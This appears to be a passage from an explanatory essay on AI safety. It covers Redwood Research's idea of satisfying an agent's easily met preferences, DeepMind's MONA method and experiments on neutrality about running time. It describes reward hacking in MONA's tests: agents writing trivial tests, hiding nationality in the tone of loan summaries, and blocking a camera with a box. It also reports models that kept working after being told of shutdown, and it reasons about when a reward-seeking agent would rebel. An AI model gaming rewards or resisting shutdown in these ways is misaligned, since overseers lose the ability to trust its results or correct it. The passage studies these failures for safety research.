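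Redwood Research informally reports trying this on Claude Opus 4.6. The model read a draft of the proposal and received a question about the Stamp Act of 1765. It could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation, the second option was limited to $50. The model said it had no such preferences and chose the donation, which shows little because the donation was at least as good. In the other conversation, the limit was $60, and the model declined to choose.

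Two conversations aren't enough to establish whether the model has preferences that are easy to satisfy. The model had also read an explanation of what the experimenter was looking for, and in a summary of its reasoning, it denied secretly wanting "a number to go up". It may have no such preference, or it may be inclined to deny having one. The full procedure would rely on the model's choices in real work instead of its answers in a chat, but nobody appears to have run it at scale.

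Even a successful trial would not solve the problem of ambitious preferences. If an agent cares 90 per cent about its score and 10 per cent about gaining power, satisfying the first preference leaves it to act on the second. Similarly, feeding people who oppose a government can give them more time and energy to organise against it. Suppose a successful rebellion would bring the agent the best easily provided reward plus something worth ten times as much. Even if the agent fully trusted that it would get the easily provided reward without rebelling, the formula implies that it would rebel once its chance of success passed about 9 per cent, or 1 in 11, because success would be worth 11 times that reward.

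Redwood Research acknowledges this objection but replies that an agent whose preferences are easy to satisfy would still lose what developers give it if it were caught. Redwood thinks the case for the proposal is strongest for agents that are too weak to take over but whose desire for a good score spoils their safety work. Developers would still need other evidence that no ambitious preferences remain, and a vastly more capable agent might be confident enough of success to rebel anyway.

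Satisfying an agent could also make it stop early. If pursuing a score kept it trying after its code had failed the tests ten times, guaranteeing that score gives its preference for efficiency more influence. The developer could train it to work hard again, but the guaranteed score might then no longer satisfy it. Redwood Research thinks satisfying the agent could also improve its work, since an agent that no longer has to chase its score might turn to what the user needs.

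The method can only work on byproducts that behave like preferences. A developer can offer a reward-seeker a guaranteed score, but no offer will stop an agent from skipping slow tests if it does so by reflex.

### Building in a short horizon

Developers can also deliberately limit an agent's horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Google DeepMind called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval. The overseer must judge how useful the action will be later without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer understands well enough to approve.

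MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.9 for writing the tests, whether they are careful or easy. Its program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the careful tests, or 1.0 for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the careful tests with 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the easy ones with 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves out the program's later reward and credits both kinds of test with 0.9, which removes the incentive to write easy ones. But since the two now earn the same reward, MONA doesn't correct an agent that already prefers easy tests.

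Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** Under ordinary training, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high reward and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less reward and wrote better programs.
- **Judging loan applications.** The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
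- **Pushing boxes into a hole.** A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The box task also shows the drawback of a short horizon. With a longer horizon, the agent was more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job reliably.

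*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looks further at this dependence on the overseer. In Google DeepMind's released data, an ordinary agent hacked the box task in 91.5 per cent of episodes, and a MONA agent with perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict good and bad outcomes. The best resulting agent didn't hack either, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

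The protection can disappear if approval depends on real results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step too small to allow unacceptable harm. That may be difficult for an agent with a terminal, where a single command can delete a database. MONA can also rule out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

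### Neutrality about running time

Developers can also try to limit an agent by training it to be indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button lengthened the episode. The researchers rewarded the agents for choosing short and long episodes about equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in whichever length they chose. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

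Neutrality about episode length differs from latency aversion, which favours short episodes. A neutral agent has no incentive to shorten or prolong its work, but it also ignores good reasons to continue. If a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent learns to collect 100. The neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5, and it falls further behind as the long episode becomes more valuable.

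Thorstad doubts that this drawback is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown when it matters. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs after being told that they would be shut down. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen. For at least some models, a clear instruction may achieve the same result as a change to training, without the drawback.

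### Designed and inherited limits

A designed limit has practical advantages over an inherited one. Its developers know how it is supposed to work, so they can look for conditions where it fails, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they made approval depend on results. They can also apply it again when they train the next model. An inherited limit may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, for example when customers complain that an agent gives up too soon and its developer loosens a length penalty to make it more thorough.

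But an agent still has to learn the limit that its training is designed to impose. MONA shortens the horizon over which training assigns credit, but the finished agent may still have a long one. Pretraining data contains many long-term plans, which a language model may imitate. A company can also reintroduce a longer horizon by accident. If it trains many agents on daily rewards and copies those with the highest totals every few weeks, it favours agents that give up some reward today to get more next week.

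The MONA experiments trained and tested agents on the same kinds of task, so they don't show whether the limit would hold in unfamiliar work. A fair comparison would give a MONA agent and an agent with latency aversion the same new tasks, then increase what each could gain from a long, forbidden plan until it pursued the plan. Until someone runs this test, developers have better reason to rely on limits outside the agent, such as a spending cap or a blocked network connection, which don't depend on what the agent has learned to avoid.
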